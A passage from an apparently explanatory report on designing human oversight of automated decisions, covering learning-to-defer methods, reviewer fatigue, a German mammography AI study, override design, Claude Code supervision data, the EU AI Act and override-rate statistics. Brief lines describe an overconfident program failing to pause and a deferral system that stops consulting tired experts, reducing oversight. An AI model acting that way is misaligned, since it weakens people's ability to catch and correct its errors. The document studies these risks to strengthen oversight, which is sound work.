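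Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule if the model can represent every possible rule, which real models can't. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that with restricted models, minimising the 2020 loss is not guaranteed to find a flawless combination of classifier and deferral rule, even when the model can represent one. Researchers have since proposed replacements.

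Mozannar and Sontag show that a limited classifier can fail under the apparently simpler approach of training it alone, estimating separately how often the expert is right, and comparing the two. In their example, the expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the two answers. Training it alone on both groups produces a line that separates the answers in neither. Training it together with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and produces a line that fits the smaller group well. However, such a classifier may be useless on the expert's cases, so the deployer cannot rely on it when the reviewers are away. Madras and colleagues suggest a training adjustment that keeps the model's own predictions good across all cases.

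### The data on human decisions

Mozannar and Sontag's method needs training cases that include the input, the true answer and the expert's decision. Few deployers would have these. The invented insurer's logs contain independent handler decisions only for claims that the model deferred, so they show little about how handlers would do on the rest. When handlers review the model's answer, it may influence their decision. The insurer also can't treat a handler's decision as the true answer, because handlers would then never appear to make mistakes.

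The insurer would have to give handlers a random sample of claims without the model's answers, then investigate each claim fully to establish the truth. If handlers got 10% of 200 low-group claims wrong, the margin of error would be about four points, small enough to place their error rate below the 17% break-even point. But the insurer would need a similar number of claims for each type it wanted to treat differently, and for each handler if it wanted to route claims to individuals.

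Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people because people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. Pooling reduces the data needed from each person but hides individual strengths. Other methods choose among several reviewers, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how researchers extended the 2020 loss to cover this choice. Training data for these methods is more expensive because the standard ones need every reviewer's decision on every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) includes the cost of obtaining those decisions in the training problem and limits how many the system may request.

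### Queues

Even a reviewer who is better than the model may have no time for the case. Suppose the insurer's handlers can clear 1,100 claims a day and the model defers 1,000. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrival and handling times, a claim's average time in the system is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

This is 1/100 of a day, or about 5 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If deferrals rise by 9% to 1,090 a day, the average rises tenfold to 1/10 of a day, or 48 minutes, and the number of claims waiting or in progress rises from 10 to 109. A real team is not a single server, and the longer average would take weeks to develop. But a threshold change that defers just 90 more of the 10,000 daily claims is enough to cause this increase, and a storm or a deliberate attempt to flood the queue could have the same effect. Above 1,100 deferrals a day, the backlog keeps growing.

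Each deferral therefore delays other claims, and the delay is longer when handlers are busier. In this queue, the thousandth daily deferral adds about 0.1 days of waiting across all claims, and the 1,090th adds 10 days. Suppose a day's wait costs the insurer 1 per claim and handlers are wrong 10% of the time. The thousandth deferral then costs about 20, as before, but the 1,090th costs 30. At that point, the insurer should let the model's answer stand even if it has a 27% chance of being wrong.

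Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a language model should pass a question to a queue for expert review. They penalize wrong answers, expert reviews and each round that a question spends in the queue. The best policy is to defer when the probability that the model's answer is right falls below a threshold, which drops as the queue grows. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review, so if questions never had to wait, the model should defer any answer less than 75% likely to be right. With the waiting penalty and slow experts, the threshold never exceeds about 69%, even when the queue is empty.

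The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it can check an answer only after deferring the question and receiving an expert's review. If a few early reviews happen to make one confidence level look reliable, the system can stop deferring those questions and never receive the reviews that would correct its estimate. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. Questions at confidence levels with few reviews are therefore more likely to go to the experts, though deferral also depends on the queue.

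They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, over 100,000 rounds. The confidence score was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the mathematics problems, the score was informative, and a rule that took it at face value did about as well as the main algorithm. On the medical questions, the score was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, the face-value rule fell short of the ideal policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning algorithm did. The language models' answers were real, but the experts were simulated and always right. The results are therefore evidence about queues and untested confidence scores, but do not show what happens when a growing backlog also makes reviewers less accurate.

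### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A handler's error rate can vary over a shift. Suppose handlers get 12% of low-group claims wrong in the morning and 20% late in the afternoon, when they are tired. Deferring such a claim costs 22 in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, compared with 27 for keeping it, so the system should defer the claim in the morning but not late in the afternoon. If an overnight wait adds only 1, holding an afternoon claim until the next morning costs 23, which is better than either afternoon option, provided the morning team has room for it.

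Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built two systems that account for such changes. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, and also receives the latest available result on whether the expert was right.

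They compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time, on three tasks.

| Task | Source of the expert's changing accuracy | Ordinary method | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Accuracy curves of three real annotators | 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% right | 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% right |
| Finding abnormalities in chest X-rays | Published fatigue curves of trainee radiologists, amplified | AUROC 0.792 and 0.774 | AUROC 0.836 and 0.806 |
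| Classifying abusive posts | Three invented curves | 90.7%, 91.1% and 93.0% right | 92.1%, 92.5% and 93.9% right |

AUROC measures how well a system ranks cases with a finding above cases without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The two X-ray figures are for a general group and an emergency-department group. The separate-rule system did about as well as the recurrent network on the first two tasks and slightly worse on the third.

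These main tests used simulated experts. Mou and colleagues also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three photograph annotators in their original order, and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the sample was too small to confirm the 0.8-point gain. The X-ray gains may be larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue curves to make differences between the methods visible.

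Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. In the photograph task, withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly. An insurer with a stable daily pattern might therefore get most of the gain from a timetable, without tracking individual handlers. That would also avoid a risk Mou and colleagues raise, that an employer could use the records to monitor its workers. They also warn that a system that stops deferring to a tired expert reduces human oversight and cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

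*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases the deferral decision partly on how much work the person has already done. It also sets upper and lower limits on the person's workload. During training, the penalty for deferring rises if the system sends too many cases, and a second penalty discourages it from sending too few. In one setting, with limits of 55% and 65%, the system decided about 40% of cases itself.

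The reviewers who are available can also change from case to case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must choose, for each case, between its own answer and whichever experts are present. It learns only whether the option it chose was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to keep track of the others. In one test, it sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert was at first reliable on two categories and guessed on the rest. The experts' specialisms then changed gradually, and their availability varied at random. The system's accuracy rose over the run, and it mostly consulted experts on articles they could classify.

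Dang and colleagues' only test with real human labels kept availability and expertise fixed. They combined labels from many people into three artificial experts and added noise, which left each expert right about 44% of the time. The system correctly classified 65.2% of photographs degraded by random noise, compared with 61.5% for a rule that sent low-confidence photographs to a random expert. But the system consulted experts on about 95% of the photographs, while the simple rule consulted them on about 55%. At the insurer's prices, errors and reviews together would cost about 44 per case under either method. A system trained for those prices would presumably defer less. None of these three studies of queues, drift and varying experts had reviewers working live with the system.

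### Mammography screening in Germany

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), observed radiologists in routine practice. It included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests.

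A commercial program, Vara MG, scored each examination for signs of cancer. Its developers had set two cut-offs so that it would tag about 60% of examinations "normal" and flag the most suspicious 1.5%. It abstained on the rest, leaving them unlabelled. Radiologists could see the normal tags in their list of cases, but the flags stayed hidden while they read the images. If a radiologist judged a flagged examination unsuspicious, the program displayed an alert called the safety net, which marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert only after the radiologist's own reading limits automation bias.

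Radiologists still read the examinations tagged normal, so the program decided no cases by itself. Its cut-offs depended on its own scores, without the comparison to the radiologists' likely errors that learning to defer would require.

For each examination, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the program's viewer or their usual one. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the program's viewer, and to the control group if neither did. The AI group included 260,739 women and the control group 201,079.

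| Measure | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

After adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Their recall rate was 2.5% lower, but the interval ran from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher, so there may have been no difference.

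The program flagged 3,959 examinations in the AI group and displayed the safety net for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. They don't know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

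The program tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Reading the tagged examinations therefore found about one cancer in every 7,700. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged examination, 30 seconds for an unlabelled one and 99 seconds for one with a safety-net alert. The time saved may partly reflect easier images and partly less careful reading. The researchers later calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations, although no site worked that way. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading.

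The main weakness of the study is that radiologists chose when to use the program, often after seeing its tag. Some read the tagged examinations in the program's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the viewer at first couldn't zoom all four images together. This put more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this, so they changed their analysis plan and reweighted the examinations to match the two groups on the radiologists involved and on whether the program had tagged the case normal.

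In the raw figures, the AI group had more recalls, and a smaller share of them found cancer. Both differences reversed after adjustment, so the conclusions depend heavily on the reweighting. Several alternative analyses gave similar results. In a test that should have shown no effect, the estimated difference was 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, which is wide enough to allow a moderate bias. The main adjustment also treated all untagged examinations alike. The program had flagged 3.7% of those in the AI group as highly suspicious and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have contained slightly more detectable cancers to begin with. A randomised trial would have avoided most of these problems. Some of the study's researchers work for Vara, which sells the program.

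Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. If the program finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screening rounds. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check this after two to three years.

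## Designing an override that people can use

The German radiologists could accept or reject every suggestion the program made. Many reviewers formally have the same right but can't exercise it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes four things a reviewer needs. The first is causal power, meaning an available action that changes the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action. The reviewer also needs self-control, which a dull or exhausting job can wear away, and intentions that fit the role. Someone with the power to override an admissions system makes the outcome worse if they use it out of racism.

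A designer has to provide a visible cue, enough time, information to judge by, authority to act without penalty, a control that takes effect, and a safe state to fall back to.

### What an override needs

Without a cue, reviewers have to find every error through their own vigilance. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the typical failure, called an omission error, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert. The safety net in the German mammography study was a cue that led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but it flagged possible human errors. A model that is confident and wrong does not flag its own error, so the cue has to come from elsewhere. At the invented insurer, a separate check could flag any invoice number that appears on two claims.

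Sterz and colleagues point out that if the chance to override lasts a split second, the reviewer may be unable to press the button at all. More often, reviewers run out of time because they have too many decisions to check. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks through its public API, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Similarly, if the insurer gives four handlers the 2,000 middle-group claims to check in an eight-hour day, they have less than a minute for each claim.

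Police in London had officers check the matches from live facial recognition, but according to Green, the officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Explaining the system's answer may not help. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people found it harder to detect a model's errors when the model was more transparent. The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the claimant's documents. It also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the model's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly counters the answer's influence, though people like such systems less.

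Reviewers with formal authority to override a system may still be discouraged from using it. Allegheny County in the United States uses a tool that predicts the risk that a child will be removed from home. Staff may depart from the tool's score, but they must give a written justification and get a supervisor's approval. Sterz and colleagues warn that having to file a report can deter people who doubt that they could explain themselves well. An evaluation of the Allegheny tool found that staff did override many of its errors, but Green lists the approval requirement among the practices that researchers still need to test. Performance measures can also discourage overrides. If the insurer rates handlers by claims cleared per hour, every override that takes ten minutes lowers their rating.

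Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to work "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a reviewer's decision that the workplace ignores by default. An override can also take effect too late. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision, but the affected person has to request it, and the remedy can come too late to prevent the harm. The insurer could have the same problem if a handler reverses a refusal at three o'clock but the letters went out at two. It has to run test claims through the whole process and check that the letter or payment changes, not just the label on the handler's screen.

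Finally, stopping must leave things in an acceptable condition. This is fairly easy in software. Anthropic notes that people can test, compare and review software work before releasing it, and a user who interrupts Claude Code halfway through is usually left with unfinished code but no damage. But Anthropic's sample of API actions also included a group that involved moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories. Some of these actions may have been simulated, but halting a real one midway could be more dangerous than finishing it. The designer has to decide in advance where such a task can stop. For the insurer, a safe stop might mean finishing the payment in progress, starting no others, and sending all new claims to the handlers' queue.

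### Where a person can step in

A person can approve each action, approve a plan, interrupt a running task, or reverse the result afterwards.

| Point of intervention | What the person judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One step, before it happens | Many prompts cause delay and fatigue |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, all at once | Errors in carrying out the plan remain |
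| Interrupting | Work in progress | The person must be watching, and earlier steps have taken effect |
| Reversing | The finished result | Some harm is permanent, and someone must notice the error |

The choice between checking before and after can be put as a calculation. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, s the reviewer's detection rate, and L the cost of a wrong action that takes effect. Let r be the share of L that a later reversal recovers. A check before the action saves p × s × L on average, while the same check afterwards saves p × s × r × L. The earlier check saves more, but it delays every action, including the right ones. If that delay costs d per action, approval in advance is better when

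p × s × (1 − r) × L > d

Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of a set of the insurer's large claims, each error costs 2,000, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Checking in advance then saves an average of 80 per claim. The insurer can rarely get money back, so reversing a wrongful payment recovers only 20% of the loss. Reversing a wrongful refusal recovers 90%, and the other 10% is for the time the claimant went without the money. Checking in advance therefore saves 64 more per payment than checking afterwards, but only 8 more per refusal. If the delay from checking in advance costs 10 per claim, the insurer should check payments before they go out and refusals afterwards.

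This assumes that reviewers catch as many errors before the action as after it. If constant prompts tire them until they catch only 5%, checking in advance saves 8 per claim, less than the 10 that a review costs. A complaint can also bring new evidence that makes a later check more accurate.

The same reasoning suggests a rough allocation for other kinds of work. The examples are based on kinds of task in Anthropic's data.

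| | A mistake costs little | A mistake costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let it run and check a sample afterwards (editing a line of code) | Approve the plan, then watch and interrupt (putting a bug fix into a live web application) |
| Hard to undo | Approve the plan once, with limits (sending meeting reminders) | Approve each action (moving reactive chemicals) |

Anthropic had Claude score the risk of such actions from 1 to 10. Meeting reminders averaged 1.7, fixes to live applications 3.6 and the chemicals 4.8. An individual action can be riskier than the average for its type. Cryptocurrency trades averaged only 2.2, but the cost of a bad trade depends on its size, so a deployer would need to limit the amount.

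If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its API, a person who approved just those would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions and have much more time for each. But the system must recognise which actions are irreversible, and any it misses will go ahead without a check. Even an error that is easy to undo is permanent in practice if nobody notices it.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

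In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how people choose between these points when the software leaves the choice to them. As users gain experience, they go from using full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions to over 40%, and from interrupting 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn lasts from when the program starts work until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that new users seldom need to interrupt because they see every action before it happens.

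Another explanation is that users review less. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns run without an interruption. The technology news site The Decoder summarised the same figures as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The drop in human involvement from 87% to 67% on harder API tasks also fits this explanation. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may account for many of the complex tasks, but it couldn't measure experience on the API.

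The published interruption rates don't include refusals at approval prompts. A user who switches to auto-approval can no longer refuse at a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts. If users refuse the other 3% and a turn without auto-approval has five prompts, about 14% of such turns would contain a refusal. If auto-approval then rises from 20% to 40% of turns, the share of all turns with a refusal falls by about 3 percentage points, less than the 4-point rise in interruptions. With ten prompts a turn, that share falls by about 5 points, and users step in less often overall. The two changes cancel out at roughly seven prompts a turn. The study doesn't report the number of prompts, so its figures can't show whether experienced users intervene more or less in total.

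Anthropic lists other explanations for its results. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The default settings also pushed new users towards manual approval, so part of the change may be people adjusting the program to their taste. The results by experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by publication, and such heavy users may supervise differently from others. The pattern may not hold in fields such as law or medicine, where checking the work can take as much skill as doing it.

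Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can accompany better results, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how closely people are watching. A better test would measure which harmful actions users catch. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of manual review with auto mode, which lets Claude Code skip permission prompts. It made auto mode the default on several plans at the same time, so new users on those plans no longer start with manual approval, and the February pattern may not recur.

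The program's requests for clarification can also help people supervise it. They were more than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the program's stops, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results and 11% were to get approval before acting. A well-timed pause gives the user a cue and time to think without interrupting steps that need no attention. But some pauses may come from product features such as Plan Mode rather than from the model's uncertainty. An overconfident program won't pause when it should, so a fixed rule is still needed to require a pause before actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo.

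Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests they ask instead whether people can monitor the system and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, but the advice is sensible for the many actions that are easy to undo. It is weaker for an irreversible money transfer.

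### What to log

To learn from overrides, the deployer needs a record of each review, including those where the reviewer let the output stand. Otherwise it can't compare the errors reviewers caught with those they missed.

| Record | Example (invented insurer) | What the insurer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Answer "refuse", confidence 92%, first page of the invoice | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the error |
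| System version | Model 4.2, abstention threshold 90% | Whether errors increased after an update |
| Decision and reason | Override: model misread the date | Which errors keep recurring |
| Time taken | 48 seconds | Whether reviewers have time to check |
| Outcome | Payment sent the same day; later audit confirmed it was due | Whether the override took effect and was right |

The first record has to preserve what the screen showed when the handler made the decision. If a receipt arrives a week later, the current file will make the handler look careless for missing it. The recorded version should cover the threshold and the screen layout as well as the model, since changing any of them can alter the override rate. The time taken is harder to interpret, because a handler who spends 20 seconds on a claim may be rushing or may have an easy claim.

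Asking handlers for reasons is useful only if it doesn't discourage them from overriding. The insurer could offer a short list of reasons with an optional comment, and also ask for a reason on a random sample of acceptances, so that handlers can't always avoid giving one by accepting. Handlers should also know what the insurer records about them and how it will use those records, because they may avoid difficult overrides if they expect the records to count against them.

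In its API study, Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session or see whether its customers reviewed the results. It therefore had to study actions one at a time, without knowing how many mistakes people caught afterward. The insurer can avoid these gaps by giving each claim a single number and including it in the records of the model's output, the review, the payment and any complaint.

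### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these design choices legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A claims system may be among them, depending on its purpose and how the deployer uses it.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

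- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police could therefore be exempt, even though face recognition has already led to wrongful arrests.

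The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version that predates this year's amendments, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. This minimum may be too short to learn from overrides. If an audit finds a wrongful payment after nine months, the insurer may already have deleted the record of what the model did. The duty also covers only the logs that the system generates automatically, which need not include the reviewer's reasons.

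Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have or protects a reviewer from being penalised for an override, though the duty to provide "necessary support" could be interpreted as covering both. In the seminar record by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few technical specifications and leaves the choice of suitable measures mainly to the provider. She also asks when oversight counts as effective enough, and how it could work for more autonomous agents. Many deployers currently have little evidence of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned it.

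They have more time to prepare than the original law allowed. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk systems embedded in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

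### Green's objection and the replies

Green argues that human oversight rules like these can make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, guidance documents and the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. In his view, all three approaches assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, and most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

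Some of Green's evidence comes from American courts, where judges receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify the system, so the Act's duty to keep reviewers aware of the bias seems weak. Green also considers the task unreasonable, because agencies adopt algorithms to predict better than people and then ask people to judge the predictions.

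His second point is about blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong face recognition match. The system's makers blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The decision to use it mattered more than anything a reviewer could do, because even a fairly good reviewer could not have made it safe. Suppose a reviewer, like the invented Anna, rejects 84% of wrong matches and 16% of right ones. Of 100 matches, about 15 wrong ones and 3 right ones would pass, so more than four in five of the remaining suspects would be innocent.

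Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Some guidance instead treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often, which might tempt deployers to set quotas for overrides.

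Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and research into what helps them do so. On certain tasks, for example, people and machines together were more accurate when the person had to choose from a short set of answers the machine proposed. The 20 cancers that German radiologists found in examinations tagged normal also offer some support. Green's own survey of the evidence includes the Allegheny staff who overrode many errors.

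How harmful overrides are also depends on how common errors are and how readily the reviewer overrides. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, Anna, with 134 justified overrides and 294 mistaken ones, does more harm than good. Ben, equally skilled but more reluctant to override, improves the result with 80 justified overrides and 42 mistaken ones. So while poor results from one group of reviewers show that giving someone the power to override isn't enough, which is Green's main point, they don't show that people can't oversee a system at all.

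Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. By this standard, a reviewer with a broken stop button is not to blame, and the deployer can share responsibility even when the reviewer is partly at fault. This answers the ethical question, but an organisation can still blame its staff. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, giving people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

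Green's position is closer to that of Gaube and colleagues than it first appears, partly because they define human oversight differently. Green means a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues also include the work on their systemic layer, and they treat all human oversight as one part of wider risk management. Green says it is an open question how much better design could improve oversight, and he describes one method as promising, which is to ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer.

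The remaining disagreement is about what an organisation has to prove, and when. Green wants government agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Without that evidence, an agency would be barred from using the algorithm in its decisions. Articles 14 and 26 require capable reviewers and a working override, but they don't require the deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it puts the system into use.

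## Reading override and abstention rates

A deployer can count how often its reviewers override the system, as banks have long done, even if it has never measured how many errors they catch. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) reports that most banks track how often credit experts override their models' ratings of companies and other banks, and that they typically act when the rate passes a fixed limit. But an override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the system, so a change in it can have several causes.

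### What an override rate consists of

Let e be the share of the system's answers that are wrong. Reviewers override a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, so the override rate is

r = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose reviewers at the invented insurer look at all 9,000 claims the system decides in a day, 230 of them wrongly. On an ordinary day they catch 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly override 1% of the right ones.

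| Situation (invented figures) | Wrong answers | s | f | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides | Override rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 230 | 60% | 1% | 138 | 88 | 2.5% | 92 |
| Reviewers stop looking closely | 230 | 20% | 0.3% | 46 | 26 | 0.8% | 184 |
| Model gets worse and reviewers catch less | 460 | 30% | 1% | 138 | 85 | 2.5% | 322 |

When the reviewers stop looking closely, the override rate drops to 0.8% and twice as many errors escape. A manager could easily mistake the lower rate for an improvement in the model, which has not changed. When the model's errors double while the reviewers catch a smaller share of them, the override rate stays at 2.5% and escaped errors more than triple.

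Mistaken overrides strongly affect the override rate because the insurer's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 38 to 1. If f rose from 1% to 2%, reviewers would make 88 more overrides a day. To add 88 justified overrides, they would have to catch 98% of the errors instead of 60%.

The override rate also depends on the abstention threshold. If the insurer began deferring the middle group, the system would decide only the high group, where its error rate is 1%. The same reviewers, with the same s and f, would then override 1.6% of its answers instead of 2.5%.

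### Working back to the error rate

If the insurer knows s and f, it can rearrange the equation to find the system's error rate:

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some ill people and flag some healthy ones. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave this correction. At the insurer, the reviewer corresponds to the test and a wrong answer corresponds to the disease. On the ordinary day, the correction gives (2.51% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or about 2.6%, which is the true error rate.

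The corrected error rate is accurate only if the values of s and f are. If the reviewers stop looking closely and the insurer keeps using 60% and 1%, the correction gives an error rate of −0.3%. According to the notes to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this correction, an estimate below zero is a sign that the assumed accuracy of the test doesn't fit the data. The insurer would then know that something was wrong with its assumptions. But it would get no warning if the model's true error rate doubled to 5.1% and s fell to 30%, because the correction would still give 2.5%.

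The insurer can estimate s and f with seeded cases, but it needs a lot of them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how uncertainty in each quantity affects the result when one language model judges the answers of another. Restated for error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/M + e² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)²

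where M is the number of reviewed answers, n₁ the number of wrong answers used to estimate s, and n₀ the number of right answers used to estimate f. The closer s is to f, the larger the variance, and if the two are equal, the override rate contains no information about the system's errors.

With one day's reviews and 200 seeded cases of each kind, the insurer's estimate of 2.6% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, too large for most purposes. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from f, because the insurer would expect only two false overrides among 200 right answers, and getting one or four by chance would change the estimate greatly. Reviewing more claims wouldn't reduce this part of the uncertainty.

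If the insurer instead investigated 400 randomly chosen claims itself, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Even with the best mix of seeded cases and unlimited reviews, the correction would need almost 40% more checked cases than a direct audit of the same precision. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, which made 56 pairs. Correcting the judge's verdicts needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only six pairs, and in none of the 56 pairs on a second set of questions with images.

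Many of these judges had high overall accuracy, but a judge that accepts nearly everything also looks accurate when most answers are right. For example, a handler who never overrode a claim would be right on 97.4% of claims. Knowing s and f is still useful for evaluating the reviewers, but to find the system's error rate, the insurer should usually check a random sample of the system's answers.

### A ceiling for credit ratings

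Tasche tried to work out how many overrides a bank should expect. A rating model gives each borrower a score and turns the score into a grade, which credit experts can accept or replace. No model fully separates the borrowers who will default from those who will survive. The greater a model's discriminatory power, meaning how well it separates the two groups, the fewer wrong ratings there are to correct. Tasche calculates the expected share of wrong ratings, the natural error rate, in three steps.

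1. Take the share of borrowers in each grade and the model's default probability for each grade, and calculate how the grades are distributed among future defaulters and among survivors.
2. Call a grade "risky" if it is more common among defaulters than among survivors, and "safe" if it isn't.
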